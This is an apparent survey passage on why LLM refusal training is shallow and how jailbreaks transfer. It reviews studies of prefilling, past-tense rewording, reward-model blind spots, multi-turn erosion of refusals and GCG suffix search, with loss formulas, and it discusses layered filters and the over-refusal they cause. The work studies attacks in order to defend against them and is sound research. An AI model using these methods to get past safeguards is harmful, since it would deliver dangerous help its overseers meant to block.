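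Later tests found that this deeper training works less well as the harmful text gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model trained this way refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens of harmful text. The model seems to have learned to recover from openings about as long as those in its training. The same study got close to 100% refusal at up to 2,500 tokens by applying a classifier to the model's internal activity, so that activity still contains a usable signal that the text is harmful, even while the model continues writing it.

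*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes a reason for the shallowness. After "I cannot help with", the rest of a refusal is easy to predict, so training on it changes the model little. The model's tendency to stay consistent with what came before also makes it vulnerable to harmful text inserted later in a reply, not just at the start. Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the reply, still worked 47.4% of the time on an unmodified Qwen3-8B in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow training as normal in current models. A company that runs its own model can at least stop users from prefilling replies.

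### Requests in the past tense

Rewording a request in the past tense is a much simpler change, and it also got past many models. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did the same thing in the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged that any of them had worked.

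| Model | Direct request | Past tense, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% |

R2D2, the HarmBench model trained against constantly updated GCG attacks, evidently got no protection from that training against past-tense requests. Allowing twenty attempts per request inflates the success rates, but a single past-tense attempt worked on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o.

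The rates also depended on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the rate fell to 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this disagreement is about what counts as harm, because a question about history can have a legitimate answer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that the o1 models often gave general information that would be less useful to an attacker.

Rewording the requests in the future tense worked less well than using the past tense, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a change of tense alone doesn't explain the failures. The safety training examples may have included more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or the models may treat historical questions as less harmful. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

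Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse harmful requests rephrased in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on another 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused more harmless requests.

Said and Sani tested tense on their newer models too. Across GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 40.0% of answers were safe when the requests were in the present tense, 15.6% when they were in the past tense and 57.2% when they were in the future tense. As in 2024, past-tense requests drew more unsafe answers than future-tense ones. But in 2024 future-tense requests worked better than direct ones on most models, while here they worked less well. The rates also can't be compared with those from 2024, because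 60% of the direct requests already got unsafe answers. The prompts included exam cheating and tampering with electricity meters, which models may not treat as seriously as weapons. Rewording can also change a request's meaning. A teacher might well ask how students cheated five years ago, and an answer that the judge marked as unsafe could be reasonable. The retest suggests that the weakness persists, but it doesn't show how much dangerous help it yields.

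### Failures that the reward model approves

Adding successful attacks to the training data helps only if the training process identifies the bad answers as bad. RLHF uses a reward model to do this. Llama 2's safety reward model did little better than chance when two answers were close in quality, so some mistakes are likely.

Suppose a user poses as a forensics expert and asks how to fake video evidence, claiming it is for a courtroom demonstration. The chatbot sometimes gives instructions and sometimes refuses. If the reward model scores the instructions 6 and the refusal 4, training makes the chatbot more likely to give the instructions, and another round of RLHF on the same prompt makes the failure worse.

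Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, built a system to look for such cases. An attacker model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a plausible request, then writes one harmful answer and one safe answer to it. The target chatbot answers the same request, and a judge rates its answer from 0 (safe) to 5. The reward model scores the two prepared answers. Combinations that expose failures become more likely in later prompts.

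If only the chatbot fails on a request, training with the existing reward model can correct it. If only the reward model fails, the chatbot doesn't yet produce the harmful answer, but later training could teach it to. When both fail on the same request, nothing in the training process penalizes the harmful answer. Liang and colleagues therefore retrain the reward model first, on pairs of harmful and safe answers, and then use it to retrain the chatbot.

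They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. The share of attacks that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%, and the share of safe answers on HarmBench rose from 75% to 95%. When they retrained only the chatbot, the HarmBench score reached 86% with 3,000 attack prompts, compared with 91% with 2,000 prompts when they repaired both models. This fits their explanation that the reward model was part of the problem, although they didn't design the two runs as a matched pair.

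The overall discovery rate doesn't separate joint failures from other failures, so it doesn't show how common joint failures are. The second search also used the same kinds of attack as the first, and the repaired system had trained on exactly those kinds. The method covers only single prompts, and it doesn't target attack strings like GCG's. To run the same test on a leading commercial chatbot, an outsider would need its reward model, which companies rarely release.

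### Refusals that weaken over a conversation

Conversations often continue after a refusal. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a language model play a user who keeps pursuing one harmful goal, either specialised medical advice or information about building weapons. They tested three open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 26B, and each model played both the user and the assistant. An automated classifier judged every reply.

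Across the models and goals, 85–100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of 51st replies. Longer conversations also give an attacker more attempts, but that can't explain this decline, because each figure covers only the replies at that point in the conversation, not earlier failures.

The simulated user's messages often became milder while the assistant's replies kept getting more harmful. Salmani and Lewis infer that the assistant's earlier concessions, which stay in the text the model reads, make further concessions more likely. If this is right, a long conversation acts rather like a long prefill that the model has written itself. However, a milder message can still request the next harmful detail, and the study covers only two goals and one judge.

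Some refusals are followed by an unsafe reply on the next turn. *TAF-MED* (2026) studied 4,000 conversations with simulated users who intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later included an unsafe one.

Leading models seem to hold out better. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measures how often an AI agent that has refused a dangerous step later carries it out. This happened after 8% of refusals by Claude Opus 4.6 and no more than 10% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. When leading models do fail, they may fail straight away. For *ADVERSA* (2026), researchers held 15 adversarial conversations with Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and three of the four jailbreaks came in the first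 round. Four jailbreaks are too few to establish a pattern, but a failure in a long conversation needn't be caused by its length.

Extra turns do not always weaken refusals. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), four of eight models refused more often in multi-turn agent tasks than in single-turn tests, and the other four refused less often. The turns in an agent task may mostly be steps of the work, without pressure from a user, which would explain why the results differ from those of Salmani and Lewis.

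Evidence is also mixed on whether a firm first refusal predicts a safer conversation. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) reports that conversations ended at similar levels of harmfulness whether the chatbot first refused outright or partly complied. In the study's statistical model, however, safer first replies did predict safer conversations overall.

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red trained less on attacks spread over several turns. Retraining by Zheng and colleagues made X-Teaming, one such attack, much less effective. More examples therefore help against these attacks, but many failures remained after the retraining.

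### Models that reason about a safety policy

Some developers now train a model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers, a method called deliberative alignment. They hope the model will apply the policy's principles to requests it has never seen, so that they don't have to supply examples of every way to disguise a harmful request. According to *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), the original 2024 work found that this method made models more resistant to jailbreaks and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

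A later test with an adaptive attack supports the claim about jailbreaks. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), repeatedly rewriting the requests worked for 68% of them on an ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B, and for 18% after the model had learned this kind of reasoning. On the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate fell only from 88% to 68%.

OpenAI trained its o1 models to reason about its usage policies, yet the past-tense attack worked on 78% of requests to o1-preview. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw in summaries of its reasoning that the model tended to identify a request as potentially harmful, then answer it because the question was about history. Reasoning about a policy doesn't lead to a refusal if the model misapplies the policy.

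Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, questioned whether a model's visible reasoning affects its decision to refuse at all. They gave about 9,250 harmful and harmless prompts to four open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B. A simple classifier could predict whether a model would eventually refuse from its internal state at the first token of its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 76–88% (guessing would give 50%).

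Many requests are easy, so an early decision isn't necessarily a bad one. The team therefore also cut the reasoning off partway and had the model produce several final answers from the same point. If q is the share of these that are refusals, then

4q(1 − q)

is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After only the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2, a value that corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5. Most of the later passages that appear to weigh the decision came when it was already all but fixed.

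Turning on reasoning changed the usual decision for at most 30% of prompts. It improved each model's handling of either harmful or harmless requests, but not both. Three models complied more often, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more often. Ri and colleagues also tested several training methods meant to encourage safety reasoning, but these mostly made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often.

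General reasoning skill does not replace safety training either. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports high attack success rates against Phi-4 reasoning models that do well on ordinary reasoning tests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training on harmless reasoning problems can even weaken existing refusals. A small amount of safety reasoning restored resistance to several attacks, including the past-tense attack, but worked less well on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts. The study suggests including such prompts in the training, which again raises the problem of choosing examples.

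### The cost of refusing more

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly turns down, usually with requests that resemble harmful ones. The past-tense experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo gives the clearest view of the trade-off, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion varied the share of refusals in the training data:

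| Refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The first step is cheap. Going from 24% to zero costs far more, and beyond that the model only becomes less useful.

Defences against multi-turn attacks can make a model refuse even more safe prompts. *TRACE* (2026) describes one with an adjustable strength. The original Llama 3.1 8B refused 5.5% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a standard over-refusal test. At the weakest setting, the model refused 12.2% of them, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time. At the strongest, it refused 47.5%, and the attacks still succeeded 23.6% of the time.

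However, the trade-off between blocking attacks and answering safe prompts depends on the method and the training data. A competing defence in the same comparison refused about as many safe prompts as *TRACE* at its weakest setting, but let through 59.3% of the attacks. When Liang and colleagues included harmless requests that look harmful in the training data, their repaired model wrongly refused 10% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 19% without those examples. They think removing the last 4.3% of failures would make the model overcautious, because many of the remaining requests are ambiguous even to a person.

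### Which failures more examples can fix

| Failure | Trigger | Likely cause | Do more examples fix it? | How current is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | A prompt that demands agreement or bans the language of refusal | Instruction-following competes with safety | For known prompts, but new combinations may work | Experiments from 2023; old jailbreaks did worse on newer models in 2026 |
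| Unfamiliar forms | Encodings or rare languages | Abilities extend beyond the safety examples | For forms the examples cover | Experiments from 2023; mixed results across languages in 2025 |
| Harmful openings | An attacker writes the start of the reply | Training acts mainly on the first few tokens | Mostly, for openings of the lengths practised | Experiments from 2024; still present in open models in 2025 |
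| Past tense | A harmful request worded as a historical question | Gaps in the examples, or history seems harmless | Yes, with more over-refusal | Strong results from 2024; a weaker retest in 2025 |
| Joint failure | A disguised request whose harmful answer scores well | Chatbot and reward model share a blind spot | Only if the reward model learns from them too | 2026, on one small model |
| Weakening refusals | A user who keeps pushing | Probably earlier concessions in the conversation | Partly, sometimes with much more over-refusal | 2026; clearest in open and smaller models |

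## Whether an attack found on one model works on another

When researchers say an attack "generalises", they could mean that the same prompts work on other models, that the same search program finds new prompts for other models, or that other models share the same kind of weakness. Any of these can be true without the others. An outsider who can't query a closed model many times needs prompts that work on it unchanged. A rival developer should worry even if none of the original prompts work on its model, because anyone can run the search again on that model. A shared weakness suggests a common flaw in how developers train their models.

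To show that prompts transfer, researchers have to send them unchanged to models that weren't used to find them. To show that a method works on other models, they have to rerun the search on each one with the same budget and judge. To show that models share a weakness, they have to describe the weakness in advance, test for it on each model, and compare the results with those from similar prompts that lack the suspect feature. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense experiments came close to this last design, since no single wording had to work on every model.

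### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. For each of four models, a search program produces one prompt for each of 100 harmful goals. The bold figures count the prompts that worked on the model they were produced for. The other figures show how many of those prompts also worked on a different model.

| Prompts found on | Tried on A | Tried on B | Tried on C | Tried on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
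| Model A | **80** | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Model B | 8 | **72** | 4 | 0 |
| Model C | 5 | 2 | **65** | 3 |
| Model D | 7 | 4 | 2 | **58** |

The method works on every model, with an average success rate of 69%. It found 275 working prompts. When each was sent to the three other models, 45 of the 825 trials succeeded, a transfer rate of only 5.5%. If a paper reported only the bold figures, it would be true that its method generalises, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the 80 prompts for model A work on every model.

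The table can't show whether the models share a weakness, so somebody would have to read the prompts to find out. If most of the successful prompts on each of the four models were framed as questions about history, the models would share a weakness even though a prompt that worked on one rarely worked on another.

A real version of this table would also need a control in which each prompt is sent again to the model it was found on, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten replies to each jailbreak prompt from each model they tested. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten replies' scores ranged from the judge's minimum to its maximum. If only 40 of model A's 80 prompts worked when resent to model A, the fair comparison for the six that worked on model B would be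 40, not 80.

Some real results follow the pattern in this table. Many of the attacks that OpenAI's attacker found against one defender worked less well on others, and the best *Claudini* algorithm needed new attack strings for Meta SecAlign.

### A suffix built on open models

The best-known evidence that prompts can transfer comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG. The researchers looked for one string of 20 tokens that would make a model comply with almost any harmful request it was appended to. They built the string on open models, whose weights they had, then tried it on closed ones.

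A program can't easily measure whether a model is complying with a request during a search, so for each harmful request the team wrote a simpler target, a compliant opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is" followed by its subject. A model that has begun this way usually continues with the harmful content. Without the repetition, a suffix could succeed by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke, which a model would also agree to.

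Write s for the suffix, xⱼ for request j, tⱼ for its compliant opening, and pₘ for the probabilities that model m assigns. The search tries to minimise

L(s) = −Σₘ Σⱼ log pₘ( tⱼ | xⱼ, s )

which is the same loss as in *Claudini*, added up over requests and models. The sums push the search towards a string that doesn't depend on the quirks of one request or one model.

At each step, the program uses the gradient of L to list the 256 most promising replacement tokens for each position. It makes 512 candidate suffixes, each with one replacement chosen at random from these lists, and keeps the one with the lowest L. Over 500 steps, the program tests about 250,000 candidates. When the suffix works on all the requests so far, the program adds another request, up to 25.

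Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna and a third using Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chat model. They also joined the three into one long suffix. They tested them on 388 new harmful requests, and the table gives the share that succeeded.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
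| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of the four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The suffixes contain no information about the closed models, so their success on those models is evidence that prompts can transfer. Even the 2.1% success rate on Claude 2 means that about eight requests worked on a model that had refused all of them when asked plainly. The rates differ enormously between models. Zou and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, may have been a good stand-in for them.

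A longer search didn't always improve transfer. In one run, transfer to closed models improved during the first half and then declined, even though L was still falling slightly. The suffix had apparently begun to overfit the models it was built on. An attack's strength on its source model is therefore an imperfect predictor of its strength on other models.

### Why a second study found so little transfer

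Less than a year later, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, built suffixes on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on 13 open models. They had some effect on a few of the models, but their average effect was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "universal". Zou and colleagues use it mainly for a suffix that works on many requests, while Meade and colleagues use it mainly for one that works on many models. The two papers largely agree that one suffix can work on many requests. On several models, suffixes that Meade and colleagues built for 25 requests also worked on unrelated ones, including requests for hate speech.

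The choice of target models explains much of the rest. Llama 2, Gemma and Starling had all learned safety from preference comparisons, through RLHF or a similar method. Most of the other open models in the study had learned to refuse only by imitating examples, and suffixes transferred to these more often. The open models that Zou and colleagues targeted included Llama 2, but also Pythia. Simply asking Pythia for a reply that starts with "Sure, here's" worked almost every time, so success on a model like that is little evidence that the suffix works.

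The studies also judged success differently. Zou and colleagues describe a success as a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, but *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) explains that their test counted any reply that contained none of a list of phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A rambling reply could therefore count as a success, and a harmful answer containing the word "illegal" would count as a failure. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful text. They also subtracted the success rate of the plain requests. Doing the same for the GPT-4 figures in the table would lower them by eight points.

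Llama Guard made the test stricter in some ways, but it was given only the first 64 tokens of each reply and would have missed anything harmful that came later. When Meade and colleagues switched to the phrase list, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but still found little transfer to GPT-4. The choice of judge therefore can't explain the whole difference. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 in the meantime, which is one reason the team put little weight on closed models.

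The two papers also count tries differently. Meade and colleagues averaged the results of three suffixes. The last row of the table above counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked, with up to eight replies from PaLM 2 to each, or 32 replies per request. If the replies were independent, a 3.3% chance of success for each would be enough to reach 66%, so the 66% figure doesn't measure how well one prompt transfers.

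The negative result is stronger because Meade and colleagues tested transfer on the same 25 requests they had used to build the suffixes. Those should have been easier than the new requests that Zou and colleagues used.

The search was also unreliable. Two of three suffixes built on both sizes of Llama 2 failed to draw a single harmful reply from either. Suffixes built on one size did not transfer to the other, although Meta had trained both in much the same way. Meade and colleagues claim that most runs of GCG fail to find a suffix that transfers to such models, and that suffixes from a single source don't transfer to most other models. They don't rule out that some suffixes can transfer, so their results are compatible with Zou and colleagues' finding that some do.

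Meade and colleagues also found evidence that models can share a weakness even when the same attack string doesn't work on all of them. They trained a Llama 2 base model to imitate the answers of the Llama 2 chat model. The copy gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests, averaged over five benchmarks, yet GCG broke it within a few steps. Two other models trained on examples of safe answers had also learned to refuse plain requests without gaining much resistance to GCG. Neither a benchmark of plain requests nor a test that replayed one fixed suffix on all three models would have revealed this weakness.

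### What predicts transfer

If the guess about Vicuna and ChatGPT is right, attacks should transfer better between similar models. Angell and colleagues tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which gave 380 ordered pairs of source and target models. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and gave each of the 10,329 resulting prompts to every model ten times. The StrongREJECT judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. The researchers call a prompt's average score its strength, and count an attack as successful on the target if the best of the ten replies scores at least 0.5.

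To measure similarity, they gave all the models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal activity at the end of each prompt. For every prompt, they found the 100 others that produced the most similar activity in the same model. If G and G′ are the resulting sets of neighbouring pairs for two models, their similarity is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

which is 1 if the models agree about every neighbour and 0 if they agree about none. Because all these prompts are harmless, the measure isn't just detecting that two models refuse the same things.

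The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Strength was never a weak predictor for very similar pairs, but its predictive power varied widely for dissimilar pairs. The relationship between similarity and predictive power was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues measured the chance that a prompt that worked on the target model had a higher strength on the source model than one that failed. A high score doesn't mean that most prompts transfer between similar models. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on the target, and these were the ten strongest on the source, the score would be perfect but the transfer rate would be about 0.1%. An attacker can use strength on the source to decide which prompts to try first, but not to predict how many will succeed.

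In the second experiment, the team tried to make models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the imitator's own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. In the largest of three such pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, prompts that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated, as did new suffixes that GCG built on the imitator. This supports Zou and colleagues' explanation for Vicuna, and it suggests that an attacker could prepare for a closed model by asking it only harmless questions.

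The imitation experiment tested only three pairs of models, and all the targets were open models without further safeguards. Imitating any capable model might also have helped attacks transfer, so an imitator of an unrelated model would be a useful control. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and that gaps in safety training are not the only cause. The experiment gives this some support, because the imitators were not trained on refusals from the models they imitated.

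Companies often adapt an open model for their products by training it further, which leaves the two models closely related. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested whether the original model's internal activity could predict which jailbreaks would work on an adapted version that the predictor had never seen. For models adapted from Llama 2 7B, the predictions were right about 75% of the time or more. The significance of that accuracy depends on how many prompts failed, since always guessing "fails" would also score 75% if three quarters of them did. Still, an attacker who knows which open model a product came from has a better starting point than one who has to guess.

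### Prompts that work on almost every model

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) reports a set of prompts that works on nearly every model, which would be an exception if most suffixes transfer badly. Its attacker model takes on a persona, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and writes a question meant to draw out risky information indirectly. The team first tried a batch of these questions on six small open models and used the results to train a filter that predicts how many of the six would give an unsafe reply. They then kept only new questions with a high predicted score. In a sample of 100,000, 373 had a predicted score of at least five out of six, so the published success rates apply to a tiny, selected share of what the attacker writes.

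To test whether the prompts transfer, the team sent the finished questions to eight larger models that had not been used to select them, took one reply to each question, and used Llama Guard 2 to judge it. All but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from the same families as the small models. The table compares the 820 hardest questions with two kinds of disguised harmful request, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon, and with plain requests from StrongREJECT. The figures are shares of prompts.

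| Prompts | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRed, hardest set | 81.8% | 43.5% | 81.5% | 83.8% |
| ReNeLLM | 74.9% | 9.7% | 41.3% | 81.3% |
| CodeChameleon | 11.5% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 87.0% |
| StrongREJECT, plain | 1.3% | 0% | 1.0% | 7.7% |

For disguised requests, success on one model does little to predict success on another. CodeChameleon almost always works on DeepSeek-V2 but almost never on Llama 3. The AutoRed questions succeed much more consistently across models, although their success rate on DeepSeek-V2 isn't the highest. The printed examples suggest that this is because the questions are harmless. In one, a satellite engineer asks about overlooked security flaws in communication protocols, and GPT-4o recommends strong encryption. In another, a dog owner asks about home remedies for an infection, and DeepSeek's model suggests honey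 and a visit to the vet. A good assistant should answer both questions, so if the judge counts the answers as unsafe, the attack will appear to work on every helpful model.

Diao and colleagues conclude instead that the danger is too well hidden for DeepSeek-V2 to detect, because it flagged only 7.8% of the hardest set when they asked whether the questions could lead to a risky reply. But we would also expect a low figure if most of the questions were harmless. GPT-4o flagged 70.2%, which fits their explanation better, although the instruction covered only potential risk.

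The study also compared the judge with three human experts on a sample of 200 entries. The F1 score of 0.83 implies that the experts agreed with at least 72% of the judge's flags, so most of the flags were correct under the guidelines that the experts and the judge shared. Those guidelines classify replies only as safe or unsafe, not by how much they would help someone cause harm. The prompts do transfer by the study's measure, but that measure doesn't distinguish serious failures from flagged replies such as advice about a sick dog.

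### The 196 prompts on other models

Hong and colleagues give good evidence that their method works on more than one model. They ran it on Llama 2, Dolly, Vicuna, GPT-3.5, a version of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions, and plain GPT-2, which had to continue film reviews. They trained a new attacker for each target but used the same reward weights throughout, so the method didn't need retuning for each model.

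The paper reports no test of whether the 196 prompts from the Llama 2 run also work on another model or with another system prompt, so that number describes only one setup. Most of the printed replies echo the wording of the system prompt used in that run.

The run also doesn't identify a weakness that other models share. One possible shared weakness is a tendency to correct slightly odd questions by denying that children, cooks or cats can do something. A researcher could test this by writing new questions of this kind, pairing them with ordinary versions, and giving both to several models with and without the system prompt. Meade and colleagues already used the same system prompt on Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat, so these would be convenient models to test. If the odd replies appeared on all three with the prompt and disappeared without it, the prompt would be a more likely cause than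 anything particular to Llama 2's safety training.

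## Tests and incidents involving deployed systems with several safeguards

Companies add further safeguards around the models in products such as Claude and ChatGPT, so a prompt that works on the model alone may fail against the product. The open models in many of the transfer experiments had no such safeguards.

### Filters, monitoring and bans

The main safeguards added to safety training are classifiers that filter the user's request and the model's answer, and either one can stop the exchange. Anthropic also uses access controls, which limit who can use a model, and offline monitoring, which looks for misuse in past conversations. A company that spots an attack can close the attacker's account or train a classifier to block the technique.

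Bans matter most against an attacker who relies on repetition. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

whereas with unlimited attempts the attacker would almost certainly succeed in the end. Ten accounts raise the chance to about 84%, so the value of a ban depends on how hard it is to open another account.

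Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one.

It is tempting to work out the strength of several safeguards by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose safety training, an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The general formula, with A, B and C standing for the three failures, is

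P(all fail) = P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | A and B)

and it gives 0.1% only if an attack that has beaten one safeguard is no more likely than any other to beat the next. Now suppose that 5% of all attacks use a rare language that none of the three can handle. Each safeguard may still miss 10% of attacks when tested alone, but at least 5% now get past all three, 50 times the first estimate.

An attacker who discovers the gap will get through every time by using the rare language. Testing each layer separately can therefore make the whole system look much safer than it is.

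### Filters trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe input and output filters that Anthropic trains from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

A model without safety training writes requests for each category on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A program produces more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known jailbreak techniques. An attacker model also writes new attacks, much as in the loop that Perez and colleagues introduced, but here the attacks serve as training data for the filters. Harmless text from contractors helps the filters learn what to let through. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the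 list and generate new examples without waiting for people to write them.

The output filter estimates after every token how likely it is that the whole answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Stopping is final, so the highest estimate so far is what counts in use. Training on that maximum alone was unstable, because only one token in each answer then provides a learning signal. With sₖ for the estimate at token k, Anthropic instead trained on

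(1 − ω) · sₖ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₖ)

and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. A filter of this kind keeps checking deep into an answer, which is where Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2's safety training had little effect.

Anthropic also designed the two filters to compensate for each other's weaknesses. It trained the input filter to block requests for answers disguised so that the output filter wouldn't recognize them, which makes the two filters less likely to fail together. But both are trained from the same rules and much the same synthetic data, so both probably miss any dangerous topic that the rules leave out.

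Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders for finding security flaws. About 183 of them took an active part. The team offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. The team estimates from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

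None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When the grader required as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. One report did seem to succeed completely, but only because a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably don't count this as a failure of the filters, but the answers would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

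The grader was again a weak point. The best reports mostly exploited the scoring, for instance with answers that gained points by being very long. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores indicate.

They also use the best participant's score of six out of ten to illustrate how much protection this gives. If a weapons project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. An attacker who could look up the missing steps elsewhere, or who failed only on the easy ones, would do much better.

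The prototype's main drawback was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a cheaper pair of filters for chemical weapons, using a smaller model and more examples of harmless content. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, these filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic tested them on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques they hadn't been trained on. The attempts worked 86% of the time on a model with safety training alone and less than 5% of the time with the filters.

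The two tests support different claims. People spent thousands of hours attacking a system that was too strict to use, while the usable system was tested against a list of attacks that couldn't be adapted to it.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer added, using a random tenth of the human testers' prompts:

| System | Attack success rate per prompt |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
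| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both prototype filters | 0.5% |

The first row is low because testers often changed a question's meaning to get it past the safeguards. Safety training did little against these prompts, and the output filter stopped three quarters of the otherwise successful attacks that the input filter had missed. To tell whether the filters fail independently, one would also need to know how many attacks the output filter stops on its own.

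Anthropic has since developed a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) cite it in *AI Security Leaderboard* when discussing filters that read the model's internal activity. They argue that these filters are often harder to fool than those that read only text, because they draw on the model's own processing of the answer.

### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

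Timm and colleagues, most of whom work at the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, ran the same attacks against leading models from four companies in June and July 2026. They used the interfaces that paying customers use, so each company's filters could also block the attacks. The harmful requests covered several domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. The team counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

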